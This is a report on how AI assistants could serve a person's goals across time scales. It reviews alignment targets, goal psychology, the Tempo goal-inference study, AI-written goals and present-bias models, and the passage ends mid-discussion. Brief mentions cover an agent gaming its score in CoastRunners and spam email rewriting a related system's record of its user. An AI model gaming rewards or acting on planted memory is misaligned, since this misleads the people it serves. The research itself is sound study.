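# Serving a person's long-, medium- and short-term goals: a problem for the alignment of AI assistants

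## Goals at three time scales and how they conflict

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people want them to pursue. *Aligned with Whom* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) divides the problem by whose goals count. A system is directly aligned if it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, whatever the effect on anyone else, and socially aligned if it also takes into account the welfare of everyone it affects. An AI assistant answers questions and carries out tasks for one person, so it mainly raises the problem of direct alignment. This can be difficult even with only one person to satisfy, because she wants several things over different lengths of time, and what she asks for tonight may work against what she is trying to do this month or with her life.

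A short-term goal is something a person wants within minutes to days, such as a request, an urge or a task. A medium-term goal is a project, plan or commitment that runs for weeks or months. A long-term goal is an aim or a way of living that a person pursues over years. These boundaries are conventional, and their exact placement matters little.

Suppose Ana is a doctoral student who wants a career in research and close ties with her family. A chapter of her dissertation is due in six weeks. On Sunday she tells her assistant to block video sites after 22:00 on weekdays. On Wednesday at 23:00 she asks it to lift the block. The career and the family ties are long-term goals, finishing the chapter is a medium-term goal, and watching a video is a short-term one. The block is harder to classify because Ana requested it in ten seconds, as she might a short-term task, but meant it to last for weeks.

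### What an assistant could align with

"Do what the user wants" can mean several things. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) mostly considers one person and one artificial agent, and distinguishes six things the agent could follow: the person's instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests, or values.

The standard objection to an agent that follows instructions is that it may take them too literally. King Midas got exactly the golden touch he asked for, and in the computer game CoastRunners, an agent that researchers had trained to maximise its score went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Ana's problem is different because her two instructions are both clear but contradict each other. The agent could always follow the latest instruction, but then the block would end whenever she asked,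 so it would hardly work as a block.

Following the intention means doing what the person meant by her words. This avoids Midas's problem of having a wish granted literally, but it requires the agent to understand a good deal about language, culture and the person. Gabriel worries that a clearly expressed intention can still be irrational or rest on false beliefs. Ana presumably intended on Sunday to protect her sleep or her writing, but on Wednesday she intends to watch something.

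Revealed preferences are the ones a person's behaviour shows. Gabriel points out that they are technically difficult to infer, because many reward functions (rules that give each outcome a number for how good it is) fit the same behaviour, and choosing among them takes contested assumptions about how rational people are. He also sees no clear reason to give these preferences authority. People choose things that harm them, out of ignorance or addiction or because they heavily discount the future, and people who have had little may have learned not to want more. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) finds that developers still tend to give users what their clicks suggest they want, although a consensus is emerging that clicks are not enough. Ana's revealed preferences would also be inconsistent, because her behaviour includes both late-night viewing and setting up the block.

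An agent could instead follow informed preferences, meaning what the person would want if she were rational and had the facts. Somebody then has to decide which of her actual preferences are mistakes. She might also still want to harm herself. Gabriel, citing David Hume, notes that a person can have full information, reason well about means, and still pursue any end. Alignment with interest is based on what is objectively good for her rather than on what she wants. Gabriel thinks people disagree less about this than one might expect, and lists goods such as physical health, education, autonomy and social relationships. All four are relevant to Ana's situation at 23:00, and they conflict.

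Values, the last candidate, concern what the agent morally ought to do. Gabriel favours principles of this kind because they can combine some direction by the user with limits that protect other people. Those limits are important in general but have little bearing on whether Ana watches a video, so the remaining options for her assistant are the instruction, the intention, the preference and the interest.

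None of these definitions specifies a time. Ana's instruction, intention and preference all differ between Sunday and Wednesday, and even her interest depends on how many years one counts. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) observes that alignment research has tended to focus on a single human operator, and calls for more attention to society. That is fair, but even a single operator's goals change over time.

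### Near and far, means and end

Goals can be ordered by time (how soon a person wants something, or how long she will pursue it) or by purpose (whether she wants it for its own sake or as a means to something else). The two orderings are easy to confuse, and the usual vocabulary adds to the confusion. For instance, *Theory Integration for Lifestyle Behavior Change in the Digital Age* condenses a nine-level model of goals into long-term goals (improving health), short-term goals (walking 10,000 steps a day) and actions (taking a particular walk). The labels refer to time, but the levels are ordered as means and ends, and someone could pursue the "short-term" step goal for thirty years.

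Goals can be ordered by purpose without differing much in time scale. *Reaching Into the Unknown* points out that the same act can count as flipping a switch, turning on a bulb, making the room brighter and making one's reading more comfortable. Each description gives a purpose for the one before it, but the whole sequence takes about a second.

Goals higher in a hierarchy tend to be longer-term, and Höchli, Brügger and Messner (2018) explain why in *How Focusing on Superordinate Goals Motivates Broad, Long-Term Goal Pursuit*. They distinguish subordinate goals ("do 40 push-ups on Wednesday afternoon"), intermediate goals ("be in good physical shape") and superordinate goals ("be healthy"). A superordinate goal needs many acts on many occasions and has no natural end point, so it usually stretches over years. They also caution that vagueness is a separate property, since "exercise more on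 the weekend" is low in the hierarchy but still vague.

A tendency is not a definition, though, and all four combinations occur:

| | An end in itself | A means to something else |
|---|---|---|
| Near | Ana rings her grandmother on her birthday tonight | Ana corrects the chapter's references tonight |
| Far | Ana spends her working life in research | Ana uses up her airline points before they expire in three years |

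An assistant that treated "long-term" as a synonym for "important" would misjudge both the birthday call and the airline points. The call takes ten minutes, but it is more a part of her closeness with her family than a step towards it, so a small act can express a lifelong value. The airline points are years away and hardly matter.

In *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration*, Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) propose that AI systems at work should hold an explicit record of a person's goals. The record deliberately separates the timing of goals from their hierarchy. "When" covers deadlines and durations, while "why" and "how" links connect each goal to the aims above it and the steps below. They argue for building such a record but do not test one. The separation seems right whether or not the proposal succeeds.

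### How goals connect

William Powers, and later Charles Carver and Michael Scheier, developed control theory, the most mechanical of several psychological accounts of how goals are linked. Its basic unit is the negative feedback loop, which works much like a thermostat (Watkins, 2011, *Dysregulation in level of goal and action identification across psychological disorders*). A person compares what she perceives with a reference value, the state she is aiming for. If the two differ, she acts, which changes her surroundings and therefore what she perceives, and the loop continues until the gap closes.

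The loops form a hierarchy in which each higher loop sets the reference value for the loop beneath it, rather than moving muscles directly. *The Take Control Course* gives an example in which the goal of being successful sets the goal of meeting work deadlines, which sets the goal of staying late to work on an important project. Ana's chain might run from being a researcher, to finishing the chapter, to writing on weekday mornings, to being asleep by midnight, to watching no video after 22:00.

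Reference values change faster at the bottom of the hierarchy than at the top; a driver makes many turns on the way to one friend's house. So a change in what Ana wants tonight is ordinary, and is weak evidence that her career goals have changed. Watkins describes people as focusing on one level of the hierarchy at a time, often following a routine with little or no reference to their higher aims. On his account, an abstract focus makes a person less impulsive and less distractible, but also less responsive to changes in her situation. Ana's silence about her career at 23:00 therefore shows neither that she has dropped it nor that she judged better on Sunday, when she did not know what her situation on Wednesday would be.

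Robert Emmons's work on personal strivings focuses more on what people's goals are than on how goals work. *Striving for the Sacred* (Emmons, 2005) defines strivings as the consciously accessible and personally meaningful objectives that people pursue in their daily lives. They concern who a person is trying to be as well as what she is trying to do, and she never fully satisfies them. Examples include not eating between meals, reciprocating kindnesses, keeping one's beagles happy and healthy, and doing what is pleasing to God. People mix levels freely when they report their goals, though tidy diagrams can make those levels look more separate.

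People also report goals that conflict. In *Conflict among personal strivings*, Emmons and King (1988) had 88 undergraduates across two studies list 15 strivings each and rate how much these conflicted. They used diaries and repeated sampling of daily experience to track the students' moods and physical symptoms. Emmons later cited the work as documenting a harmful effect of goal conflict on well-being, but a study of this kind is weak evidence of an effect, since unhappy people may see more conflict among their goals.

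Real goals are messier than the neat pyramid that the stacked loops suggest. *A theory of goal-systems* (Kruglanski, Shah and colleagues, 2002) applies ideas from the study of cognition to motivation, and work in this tradition treats goals and means as a network. Three patterns in the network are of particular interest. Under equifinality, several means serve one goal, as when Ana can move the chapter forward by writing early in the morning or by spending Saturdays in the library. Under multifinality, one means serves several goals, as when she takes the draft to her parents' house for a weekend. Such means let a person pursue competing goals together, but *The quest for multifinality in goal pursuit* notes that they are likely to be only some of the means to any one goal, so anyone who insists on them has fewer options.

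The last pattern is counterfinality, where a means to one goal harms another. Video helps Ana unwind but makes her lose sleep. *Counterfinality* proposes that a means seems to serve its goal better the more it damages an important alternative goal, which would help explain why chocolate appeals so much to someone on a diet. If that is right, the video may look more relaxing to Ana because it takes time away from the chapter, and she would ask for it more forcefully than its actual benefit to her warrants.

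*Aiming at a Moving Target* (Gorges and Grund, 2017) distinguishes resource conflict, where goals draw on the same limited time, money or energy, from inherent conflict, where the goals or the ways of reaching them are incompatible. A manager who wants to be friends with her staff but also has to evaluate their performance faces an inherent conflict. Ana's career and family mostly compete for time, which is a resource conflict.

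Gorges and Grund point out that people asked to list their current goals typically name between 10 and 15, and that these may not conflict in the abstract. Being a good friend is compatible with being successful at work, for example, until an evening when there is both a party and a task to finish. A person may not notice the conflict before then. So Ana could sincerely tell her assistant on Sunday that her career and her family don't conflict.

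### Five sources of conflict

People weigh these goals against each other all the time, often without being aware of it. Korinek and Balwit warn that an AI system may instead optimise one subgoal to the detriment of the rest. Ana's assistant could favour the video at the expense of the chapter, or protect the chapter at the expense of something it has no record of. Her request on Wednesday fits at least five different situations.

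1. The assistant lacks the higher goal. Molinaro and colleagues argue that the reasons behind a task usually go missing even when the user specifies the task completely. Ana set up the block without mentioning the chapter, so in the assistant's records it looks like any other setting.

2. Ana is subject to present bias, extra weight on what happens now beyond any steady discounting of the future. Such a bias can produce time inconsistency, a preference between two options that reverses merely because one of them has come nearer. On Sunday she preferred a good night's sleep on Wednesday to another episode, and on Wednesday, with nothing changed except that the episode is now one click away, she prefers the episode.

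3. A sound plan has met circumstances that it did not foresee. A conference has just posted the recording of a talk that Ana needs for the section she is writing tomorrow morning.

4. Two long-term goals compete for the same hour. Ana's brother, who lives abroad and is rarely free, has asked her to watch a film with him online tonight.

5. The goal has changed. Over the past month Ana has decided that she does not want a research career after all, and the block now protects a chapter that she no longer means to finish.

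More than one of these can be true on the same night. Ana's brother may really be waiting, and she may also be tired enough to overrate an evening in front of a screen. If both are true, her honest answer to "why?" would probably mention only her brother.

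## Finding out what a person's goals are

An assistant can learn about Ana's goals by asking her or by watching what she does. If it asks, she will mention whatever comes to mind, which may leave out much that matters to her. If it watches, it has to guess which goals her behaviour serves. Researchers have studied both methods, and the most promising systems combine them.

### Asking

People are bad at listing their own objectives. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked participants to write down everything they wanted from an important decision. The participants then ticked the objectives that were relevant to them on a master list of about 30, and marked which of these they had already written down in some form. The other ticked objectives counted as omissions.

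In the most realistic of the three studies, 28 business students choosing a summer internship had a week to think, with a reminder halfway through. They ticked 14.8 objectives on average, 7.9 of which were missing from their own lists. They later rated each objective's importance from 1 to 9, giving an average of 7.4 to the ones they had listed and 6.8 to the ones they had missed. In another of the studies, executive MBA students looked back on their choice of programme, and 35% of them had not listed the objective they later ranked first.

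Ticking a box is easier than writing a sentence, so people may have ticked some of the objectives they had "omitted" only because they sounded sensible. The importance ratings are evidence against this, since a decoy the researchers included in the internship ratings, the chance to mentor other employees, averaged only 2.9. Bond and colleagues did not test whether people who overlook objectives go on to make worse decisions, though some probably do.

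They also describe a consulting case at the technology company Seagate, where one of them interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each about the objectives of a new software business. On average, each executive named 36% of the 39 specific objectives on the combined list. The group later agreed that the list described what the company wanted, but each executive may not have personally held all 39 objectives, so the 36% figure may overstate how many of their own objectives they forgot.

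To find out why people miss so many of their own objectives, the same researchers showed 94 students how many they had missed when choosing a poster, and asked them to explain why (*Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010). About half of the 78 usable answers amounted to having thought too narrowly, and about a third to not having thought hard enough. The researchers also reanalysed their earlier data and found that people listed many objectives from one category and few from another. Some of that gap would appear by chance, because the researchers picked out each person's best and worst categories after seeing the lists.

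Their experiments on prompting are more convincing. Twenty doctoral students listed an average of 7.25 objectives for choosing a dissertation topic. After seeing headings that separated academic or professional aims from personal ones, and their time as students from their lives afterwards, they added an average of 4.5 more. A second attempt might have helped even without the headings, so Bond and colleagues gave some MBA students headings from the start. These students listed an average of 12.7 objectives, against 9.2 for those given a blank page. Telling people that their list was missing important objectives and challenging them to add more also helped, but giving examples did not reliably help.

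The headings matter because they cover more than one time scale. Bond and colleagues cite research suggesting that people tend to think about either the near or the distant future when making a decision, and so list short-run or long-run objectives but not both. They did not test this directly. Still, an assistant that asks Ana "What are your goals?" will probably get a worse answer than one that asks what she wants from her work this month and in ten years, and then asks the same about her family.

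### Watching

A person's behaviour fits too many goals to show which one they have, as Gabriel noted of revealed preferences. *What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who works out the cost of living in another city and messages their partner about its schools. This person is probably planning to move, but they might want to build a stable home for a growing family, or to get away from a community where they no longer belong. More data won't always settle the question, since someone with either goal would do much the same browsing.

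Molinaro and colleagues also point to the difficulty of inferring goals, which concern the future, from evidence about the past. If Ana decides today to ring her grandmother every week, her files and messages contain no sign of it yet.

It is hard to tell how often inferences about a person's goals are right. Checking one requires knowing the person's real goals, and the obvious way to learn those is to ask the person, whose own account is incomplete. In practice, an inference tends to be counted as accurate if the person agrees with it.

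Asking and watching fail in different ways, however, so they are useful together. The students in the internship study could recognise objectives they had not recalled. An assistant can infer a similar master list of goals from one person's behaviour, and she can then accept, correct or reject each item. Molinaro and colleagues recommend roughly this arrangement, and Sapkota and colleagues have built a version of it.

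### How Tempo works

Their system, Tempo, is a Mac application that takes screenshots while a person uses her computer and infers her long-term goals from them. A program on the computer first deletes screenshots that contain things like credit card numbers, and a further filter blocks information the person would not be expected to share. A language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, then builds a four-level hierarchy.

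1. **Operations** are single things that the person did, such as browsing YouTube results for classical music. The model transcribes a run of screenshots and extracts the operations without any claim about their purpose.

2. **Actions** are runs of operations with a shared intent. The model looks for changes of intent rather than changes of application. In one example, messaging a friend about football, searching for a player's retirement and reading his biography became a single action of following up on the conversation.

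3. **Activities** are recurring patterns of actions with a common motive, often spread over several days. One prompt proposes groupings, and another compares them with the existing activities and decides whether to match, revise, merge or add. An activity stays provisional until it turns up repeatedly.

4. **Strivings** are ongoing personal pursuits in Emmons's sense. The model drafts them from the activities and then criticises its own draft. One of the checks is whether the person could ever tick the item off as finished. If she could, it is a project rather than a striving.

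In this report's terms, activities are roughly medium-term goals and strivings are long-term ones. One action can belong to several activities, and one activity can support several strivings, so the three form a network.

Tempo's inferences go further beyond the evidence at the higher levels. Over a few days, the paper's first author watched classical music performances, ordered food, looked into health-monitoring services and followed election news. Tempo combined these into an activity about managing homesickness and cultural identity. It then grouped that activity with research into health monitoring for the family, under a striving to preserve ties with family and culture while living abroad. This interpretation may be right, but people who aren't homesick also order food and listen to music.

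Tempo therefore starts with a questionnaire. Its twelve questions cover the person's roles, a typical weekday, what takes up her time, sources of stress and recent changes in her life. They also cover what matters most to her or worries her most in six areas: work, relationships, personal growth, health, finances and education. The answers go into the model's prompts along with the screenshots. Sapkota and colleagues stress that they do not ask people to state their goals, although asking someone what matters most to her in her career comes fairly close to that.

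The person can also edit the result by rewording a striving or activity, moving an activity to a different striving, merging two entries, or removing one. For instance, the first author found that Tempo had filed Slack notifications about administrative work under an attempt to build professional visibility. Removing that activity led Tempo to reassign the actions under it and merge two strivings.

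When a user rewords an entry, Tempo marks it as the user's own and instructs the model to keep the exact wording in all later inferences. If the model tries to change the entry anyway, code blocks the change. This stops the system from gradually overriding the user's edits, but it also keeps outdated entries in place unless the user remembers to change them. Sapkota and colleagues suggest that future systems should prompt people to revisit old strivings.

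### A week of screenshots from 14 people

Sapkota and colleagues recruited 19 people by word of mouth and through their university's internal channels, and 14 finished the study with enough screenshots to analyse. Eleven of the 14 were doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers, so the sample is narrow, but most of the participants resemble Ana.

Three versions of the system ran on the same screenshots for a week. One was the full system, one lacked the questionnaire, and one lacked both the questionnaire and the hierarchy, so it inferred strivings directly from observations. Participants then rated the strivings from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree), without knowing which version had produced them. They judged whether each striving was accurate, currently mattered to them, described an aim rather than one way of reaching it, and was an ongoing pattern in their lives. They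 also judged whether each set as a whole captured what they were trying to achieve, showed them something new, and reflected what mattered to them rather than what they happened to do.

| | Full Tempo | No questionnaire | No questionnaire or hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strivings rated +1 or higher for accuracy | 80% | 79% | 79% |
| Average accuracy | 1.25 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Average for "currently matters to me" | 1.46 | 1.16 | 1.38 |
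| Average of the four ratings of single strivings | 1.24 | 1.14 | 1.19 |
| Average of the three ratings of the whole set | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Strivings per person | 4.9 | 6.1 | 6.6 |

The 80% figure is encouraging, but neither the questionnaire nor the hierarchy explains it, because the simplest version did about as well.

There is weak evidence that the questionnaire slightly improved individual strivings. The estimated gain is 0.29 points (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.57) after adjusting for differences between people and in the number of strivings. However, the unadjusted gap is only 0.10 points, and the simplest version's average falls between the other two. The clearest difference was in whether a striving mattered to the person, where 87% of strivings were rated positively with the questionnaire and 73% without it.

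The hierarchy made no detectable difference to individual strivings but improved the set as a whole by 0.72 points (0.10 to 1.34). The largest improvement was in whether the set reflected what mattered to the person. One participant complained that the simplest version listed things he merely did, like using a terminal or watching YouTube. Entries like these could all be accurate and still lead an assistant to conclude that watching videos was one of Ana's main aims in life.

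Participants were sometimes startled by how well Tempo had described them. Their reaction is hard to interpret because people readily accept vague descriptions of their personality as uniquely true of themselves (the Barnum effect). Sapkota and colleagues acknowledge this problem and report that several participants accepted strivings they found validating without checking the evidence. The study also had no comparison group that simply wrote out their goals, with or without good prompts, so it does not show that a week of screenshots reveals anything that a well-designed interview would not.

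#### What Tempo got wrong

Some errors came from the onboarding questionnaire. One participant objected that they were "not pivoting to a career as a software engineer", and another felt that Tempo had read too much into mundane actions because of their answers. Context that helps the model choose between interpretations can also make it confident in one that the behaviour doesn't support. In other cases Tempo merged unrelated activities because they looked similar or happened at about the same time.

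The strivings were also too often about work, because people do much of their work on a computer, while relationships and health leave fewer traces there. This error would systematically favour Ana's chapter, since screenshots would capture hours of her writing but not a walk with her mother.

Being observed also changed participants' behaviour. One worked harder than usual, one suppressed distractions, and one blocked WhatsApp entirely. A system that watches people on their best behaviour may learn who they would like to be, which is useful but differs from what they usually do. A few participants said they became less aware of being watched as the week went on.

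Finally, a week is too short to show that a goal is long-term. Many of the strivings, such as building a company, plainly extended beyond the study, but nobody checked whether Tempo would infer the same ones months later or detect changes in them.

#### Whether people could correct it

At the end of the week, participants edited their strivings in two views. One showed the full hierarchy, so they could trace a striving down through activities and actions to the screenshots. The other showed each striving next to the raw screenshots it was based on. The hierarchical view averaged 1.82 across seven ratings of the editing experience, and the screenshot view averaged 0.85. The difference was largest for understanding why the system had produced each goal (2.14 against 0.00).

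The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the hierarchy, because the hierarchical view contained strivings from full Tempo and the screenshot view contained strivings from the simplest version. People may have found better strivings easier to understand. Still, participants' comments suggest that the intermediate levels helped. With only screenshots, they could often see that a goal was wrong but couldn't work out where the mistake came from. Two of the 14 preferred the screenshots, partly for their simplicity. Because there was only one editing session, the study can't show whether binding edits improve later inferences.

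Participants also had the familiar problem of recalling their own goals. One said that when a striving was wrong, "I don't really know what the goal is myself", and wanted Tempo to offer a few alternatives to choose from. That is a natural request, but Tempo would then be writing the goal instead of the person.

### Goals that an AI wrote

In *Optimized but Unowned*, Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a language model writes people's goals for them. In early 2026, 470 American adults each wrote a reflection on their past year. The researchers randomly assigned them either to write three goals for themselves or to receive three that GPT-5.2 had drafted from the reflection. Those who received goals retyped them word for word, so that both groups did some typing.

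The AI's goals scored higher on the usual checklist of whether a goal is specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. Another language model gave them an average of 4.69 out of 5, against 3.70 for the goals people wrote themselves, and human raters found a similar gap in a sample of 90 goals. But people felt that the AI's goals were much less their own (4.19 against 6.22 on a seven-point scale) and were less committed to them (4.53 against 6.05).

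Two weeks later 332 people returned, in similar proportions from both groups. Of those who had written their own goals, 72.8% said they had acted on at least two of the three, compared with 46.6% of those with the AI's goals. These figures are based on people's own reports of taking at least one concrete step towards a goal, so they are weak evidence of whether anyone achieved one.

There are two explanations, and they have different implications for an assistant. Chi and colleagues favour the view that writing a goal helps make it one's own. They found that the sense of ownership accounted for about a third of the difference in action. This estimate is less reliable than the difference in action itself, because they randomised who wrote the goals but only measured ownership.

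The other explanation is that the AI wrote the wrong goals. It worked from one short text about the participant's past year, written in answer to questions that avoided the subject of goals. People given its goals agreed much less strongly that a goal reflected what they truly wanted (4.92 against 6.30). The checklist's relevance score can't show whether the goals fit, because the raters didn't know the participants. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure personal fit and that a better-informed system might narrow the gap. A system like Tempo could help by learning more about the person if poor fit was the main problem, but better inference would not be enough if the main problem was that people hadn't written the goals themselves.

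The experiment also tested an extreme case, in which people could not change any of the wording. Chi and colleagues recommend that the person write a first draft, the AI suggest improvements, and the system ask whether the result feels like her own goal. This seems sensible, but they did not test it. They also found that the loss of ownership was about 55% larger among people with low confidence in their general abilities than among those with high confidence. They expect less confident people to be the most likely to want help.

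Good questions alone may provide much of the benefit. Chi and colleagues cite an experiment by Schimpf and colleagues (2026) in which people who used an AI coach for career goals made more progress over two weeks than people who had no support, but not more than people who completed a written questionnaire on the same topics. The Tempo participant wanted to choose from several suggested goals, which lies somewhere between writing a goal and receiving one. Neither Tempo's evaluation nor the experiment by Chi and colleagues shows how committed people would be to a goal they chose that way.

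### Keeping a record of goals

If authorship matters, an assistant should remember who wrote each goal. The "goal layer" that Molinaro and colleagues propose would record whether a goal's content came from the person or from the system. It would also record what the person wants to bring about, why, how, when and where (in which documents, tools or places), as well as who is responsible and who else is involved. A blank answer would show the assistant what it might need to find out. The layer would also include the goal's revision history and whether the person is pursuing the goal, has completed it or has abandoned it.

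In their illustration, a solid outline marks a goal that the person has set or endorsed, and a dotted outline marks one that is provisional or inferred. They argue that an inferred goal should not automatically be given the same status as an endorsed one. Without a marking like this, a guess that stays in the record long enough could be mistaken for something Ana said.

The proposal leaves several practical problems unsolved. Goals go out of date at different speeds, and asking the person to confirm every change would be tiresome. Research and other exploratory work may need goals that stay vague, and a form with seven boxes could discourage that. An assistant can also have a perfect record of someone's goals and still act against them, which is why Molinaro and colleagues call the layer infrastructure for alignment rather than a solution to it.

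The harder problem is deciding who can read the record. Molinaro and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, warn that a record meant to help a worker could enable excessive monitoring or become a way of deciding what she should pursue. Suppose Ana's university provides her AI assistant, and she has begun to doubt that she wants a research career. Telling the assistant would help it to help her, but her supervisor might also be very interested in her doubt. If she suspects that he can read the record, she will probably keep the doubt to herself, and the record will be wrong about the most important thing in it. Molinaro and colleagues say that not every goal should be visible to every manager, organisation or AI system, but they do not specify who would set or enforce the limits.

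Records on a personal computer are also risky. Sapkota and colleagues point out that Tempo's hierarchy can be more sensitive than any of the screenshots behind it, because it combines weeks of behaviour and adds an account of the person's motives. They recommend protecting it as carefully as a password. Tempo stores the screenshots and inferences on the user's own machine but sends material to Google's cloud for interpretation. In the study, a university agreement ruled out using the data to train models, but ordinary users may not have such an agreement. An attacker could also try to plant false goals. Earlier research on a related system showed that spam email could rewrite what the system recorded about its user.

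Tempo lets people pause recording and exclude applications, but these controls only work if people remember to use them, and one participant forgot that the system was running.

### A record for Ana

Suppose that Ana's assistant has asked her about her goals under several headings, and that she has let it see her calendar and documents but not her screen. By 23:00 on Wednesday its record might look like this:

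| Goal | Source | Confidence that she holds it | Last confirmed | Links | Conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have a career in research | Ana's answer to a question | High | Two months ago | The chapter serves it | Time with family |
| Stay close to her family | Ana recognised it on a list of suggestions | High | Two months ago | Calls and visits serve it | Time for research |
| Finish the chapter by the deadline | Inferred from her calendar and files; Ana then confirmed it | High | Ten days ago | Serves the research career | Late nights |
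| Sleep more | Inferred from the hours at which she edits documents | Low | Never | The block may serve it | Late-night video |
| Keep video sites blocked after 22:00 on weekdays | Ana's instruction | High | Sunday | May serve the chapter, her sleep or both (inferred) | Tonight's request |
| Lift the block tonight | Ana's request | High | Just now | Unknown | The block |

The confidence column rates how certain it is that Ana has a goal, not how much the goal matters to her. She certainly wants the block lifted, but that might be the least important entry in the table. Some of Tempo's high-confidence strivings were wrong, so a guess should probably stay at "low" until Ana has seen it, however confident the model is.

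Entries in some rows go out of date faster than in others. A career goal that Ana confirmed two months ago is probably still current, but a request from two months ago is almost no evidence of what she wants tonight. The links also need their own sources. Ana never said what the block was for, so its connection to the chapter is the assistant's guess, even though the block and the chapter each came from her or have her approval.

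The "unknown" in the last row is the entry the assistant most needs to fill in, and better records of the past may not help. If Ana's brother rang her an hour ago and suggested a film, the plan is not in her calendar or documents, and the assistant will find out only if she mentions it.

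## Reading goals from inconsistent choices

If Ana doesn't say why she wants the block lifted, her assistant can try to work out the reason from what she has done. Her choices on Sunday and Wednesday conflict, so the assistant needs to explain how one person comes to make both. The best-studied explanation is based on how people value the future.

### Three ways to discount the future

People usually give less weight to rewards and costs that are further away. Economists describe this with a discount function, which gives the weight of something t days from now. Three are common:

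- **Exponential:** the weight is γ^t, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The weight falls by the same percentage every day.
- **Hyperbolic:** the weight is 1/(1 + kt). It falls quickly at first and then more slowly, and a larger k means steeper discounting.
- **Quasi-hyperbolic:** the weight is 1 for anything that happens now and βδ^t for anything later. Here δ is ordinary steady discounting, and β is an extra reduction that applies to everything except the present. Present bias means that β is below 1.

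Under exponential discounting, the relative weight of two dates depends only on the gap between them, so a preference never reverses just because time has passed. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) restates an old result that no other form of discounting has this property.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, illustrate hyperbolic discounting with a choice between $100 on one day and $110 the day after. With a discount rate of k = 1, $110 tomorrow is worth 110/2 = 55 today, so the person prefers $100 today. If both payments are 30 days further off, the person prefers the $110, which is now worth 110/32 = 3.44, while the $100 is worth 100/31 = 3.23. When the thirtieth day arrives, the person takes the $100 instead.

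The quasi-hyperbolic version makes the arithmetic easier. Suppose a task costs 6 units of effort and brings a benefit of 8 a day later, with β = 0.5 and δ = 1. Its value is:

- seen from the day before: 0.5 × (−6) + 0.5 × 8 = **+1**
- seen on the day itself: −6 + 0.5 × 8 = **−2**

For Ana, the effort might be giving up the video, and the benefit might be a clear head for writing the next morning. On Sunday both are in the future, so she discounts them equally and the block looks worthwhile. On Wednesday night the effort counts in full, while the benefit still counts for half. Steady discounting can't produce this reversal. Without β, the task is worth −6 + 8δ on the day and δ times that the day before, so the two values always have the same sign.

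What a person with such preferences does also depends on whether she foresees the reversal. In an example from Skalse and Abate, joining a gym has a value of −1, exercising −16 and the later benefits +30, with hyperbolic discounting and k = 1. At the start, joining and then exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = +1. Once she has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1. The example compares three people with the same goals and discount function. A naive person doesn't foresee the change, so she joins but never exercises. A sophisticated person foresees it and doesn't join. A resolute person sticks to her initial preferences, so she joins and exercises.

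Ana's block suggests that she is at least partly sophisticated. If she were fully sophisticated, she would have foreseen Wednesday's request and asked for a block that the assistant could not lift. Strack and Taubinsky (2021) report in *Dynamic Preference “Reversals” and Time Inconsistency* that studies typically find people only partly aware of their own inconsistency.

### Working backwards from choices

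Planning starts from goals and beliefs and works forward to actions. Inverse planning goes the other way. The assistant considers many possible sets of goals, works out how a person with each set would act, and gives more credence to the sets that predict what the person actually did. In symbols:

P(goals | actions) ∝ P(actions | goals) × P(goals)

Much of the computer science literature calls this inverse reinforcement learning. The term P(actions | goals) requires a model of how people choose. In the standard model, a person is consistent but sometimes makes mistakes. She takes each action with a probability proportional to e^(α × value). If α is zero, she chooses at random. If α is positive, she makes large mistakes less often than small ones, and as α grows she almost always takes the best option.

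If Ana chooses each night between going to bed and watching a video, and watches on a share p of nights, the best-fitting difference in value under this model is ln(p/(1 − p))/α in the video's favour, which is positive whenever p is more than half. So if she watches on four nights out of five, the video gets the higher value and the fifth night counts as a slip.

Random slips cancel out over a long record of choices, but a bias pushes the same way each time, so more data makes the model more confident in the wrong answer. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict his smoking very well and still fail to identify what he values. Systems that infer what people want from their clicks can make the same mistake.

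The standard model also has trouble explaining Ana's block. Someone who reliably follows through on her plans gains nothing by removing an option in advance, so the model would have to treat Sunday's instruction as another slip.

### Building the bias into the model

Evans and colleagues replaced the consistent person with one who may discount hyperbolically and may have false beliefs. Their setting is a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut chain. Alice, an invented character, sets off along the shortest route to the café but goes into a donut shop on the way. This makes little sense for a consistent person. If she wanted a donut, the other branch was closer to where she started, and if she wanted the café, she should have kept walking. Beth has similar tastes but takes a longer route to the café that avoids the donut shop.

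In the model, Alice, who is naive, and Beth, who is sophisticated, differ only in how they predict their own later choices. Both value a reward d steps away at 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. Alice predicts her later choices using the discounted values she has now. Beth resets the delay to zero at each future step, so she correctly predicts that a donut will tempt her when she is next to it. Each restaurant gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, so the model can represent food that is more rewarding while she eats it than afterwards.

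To infer a person's goals, the program tests combinations of tastes, beliefs about which shops are open, discount strength, randomness and type of planner. It scores each combination by how well it predicts the person's route. From Alice's walk, it infers that she either chooses very erratically or is naive. If she is naive, she must prefer the café, since she set out for it, but not strongly enough to resist the donut.

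In one example, a person makes three trips, eating donuts on two and taking Beth's detour to the café on the other. A model that doesn't allow for time inconsistency infers that she prefers donuts. The model of Evans and colleagues gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café, because the detour is hard to explain unless she was avoiding temptation.

They then showed the three trips to 50 people, 54% of whom thought she preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so the judges may have been evenly split. Even that result differs greatly from a simple count of her choices, which would favour donuts two to one.

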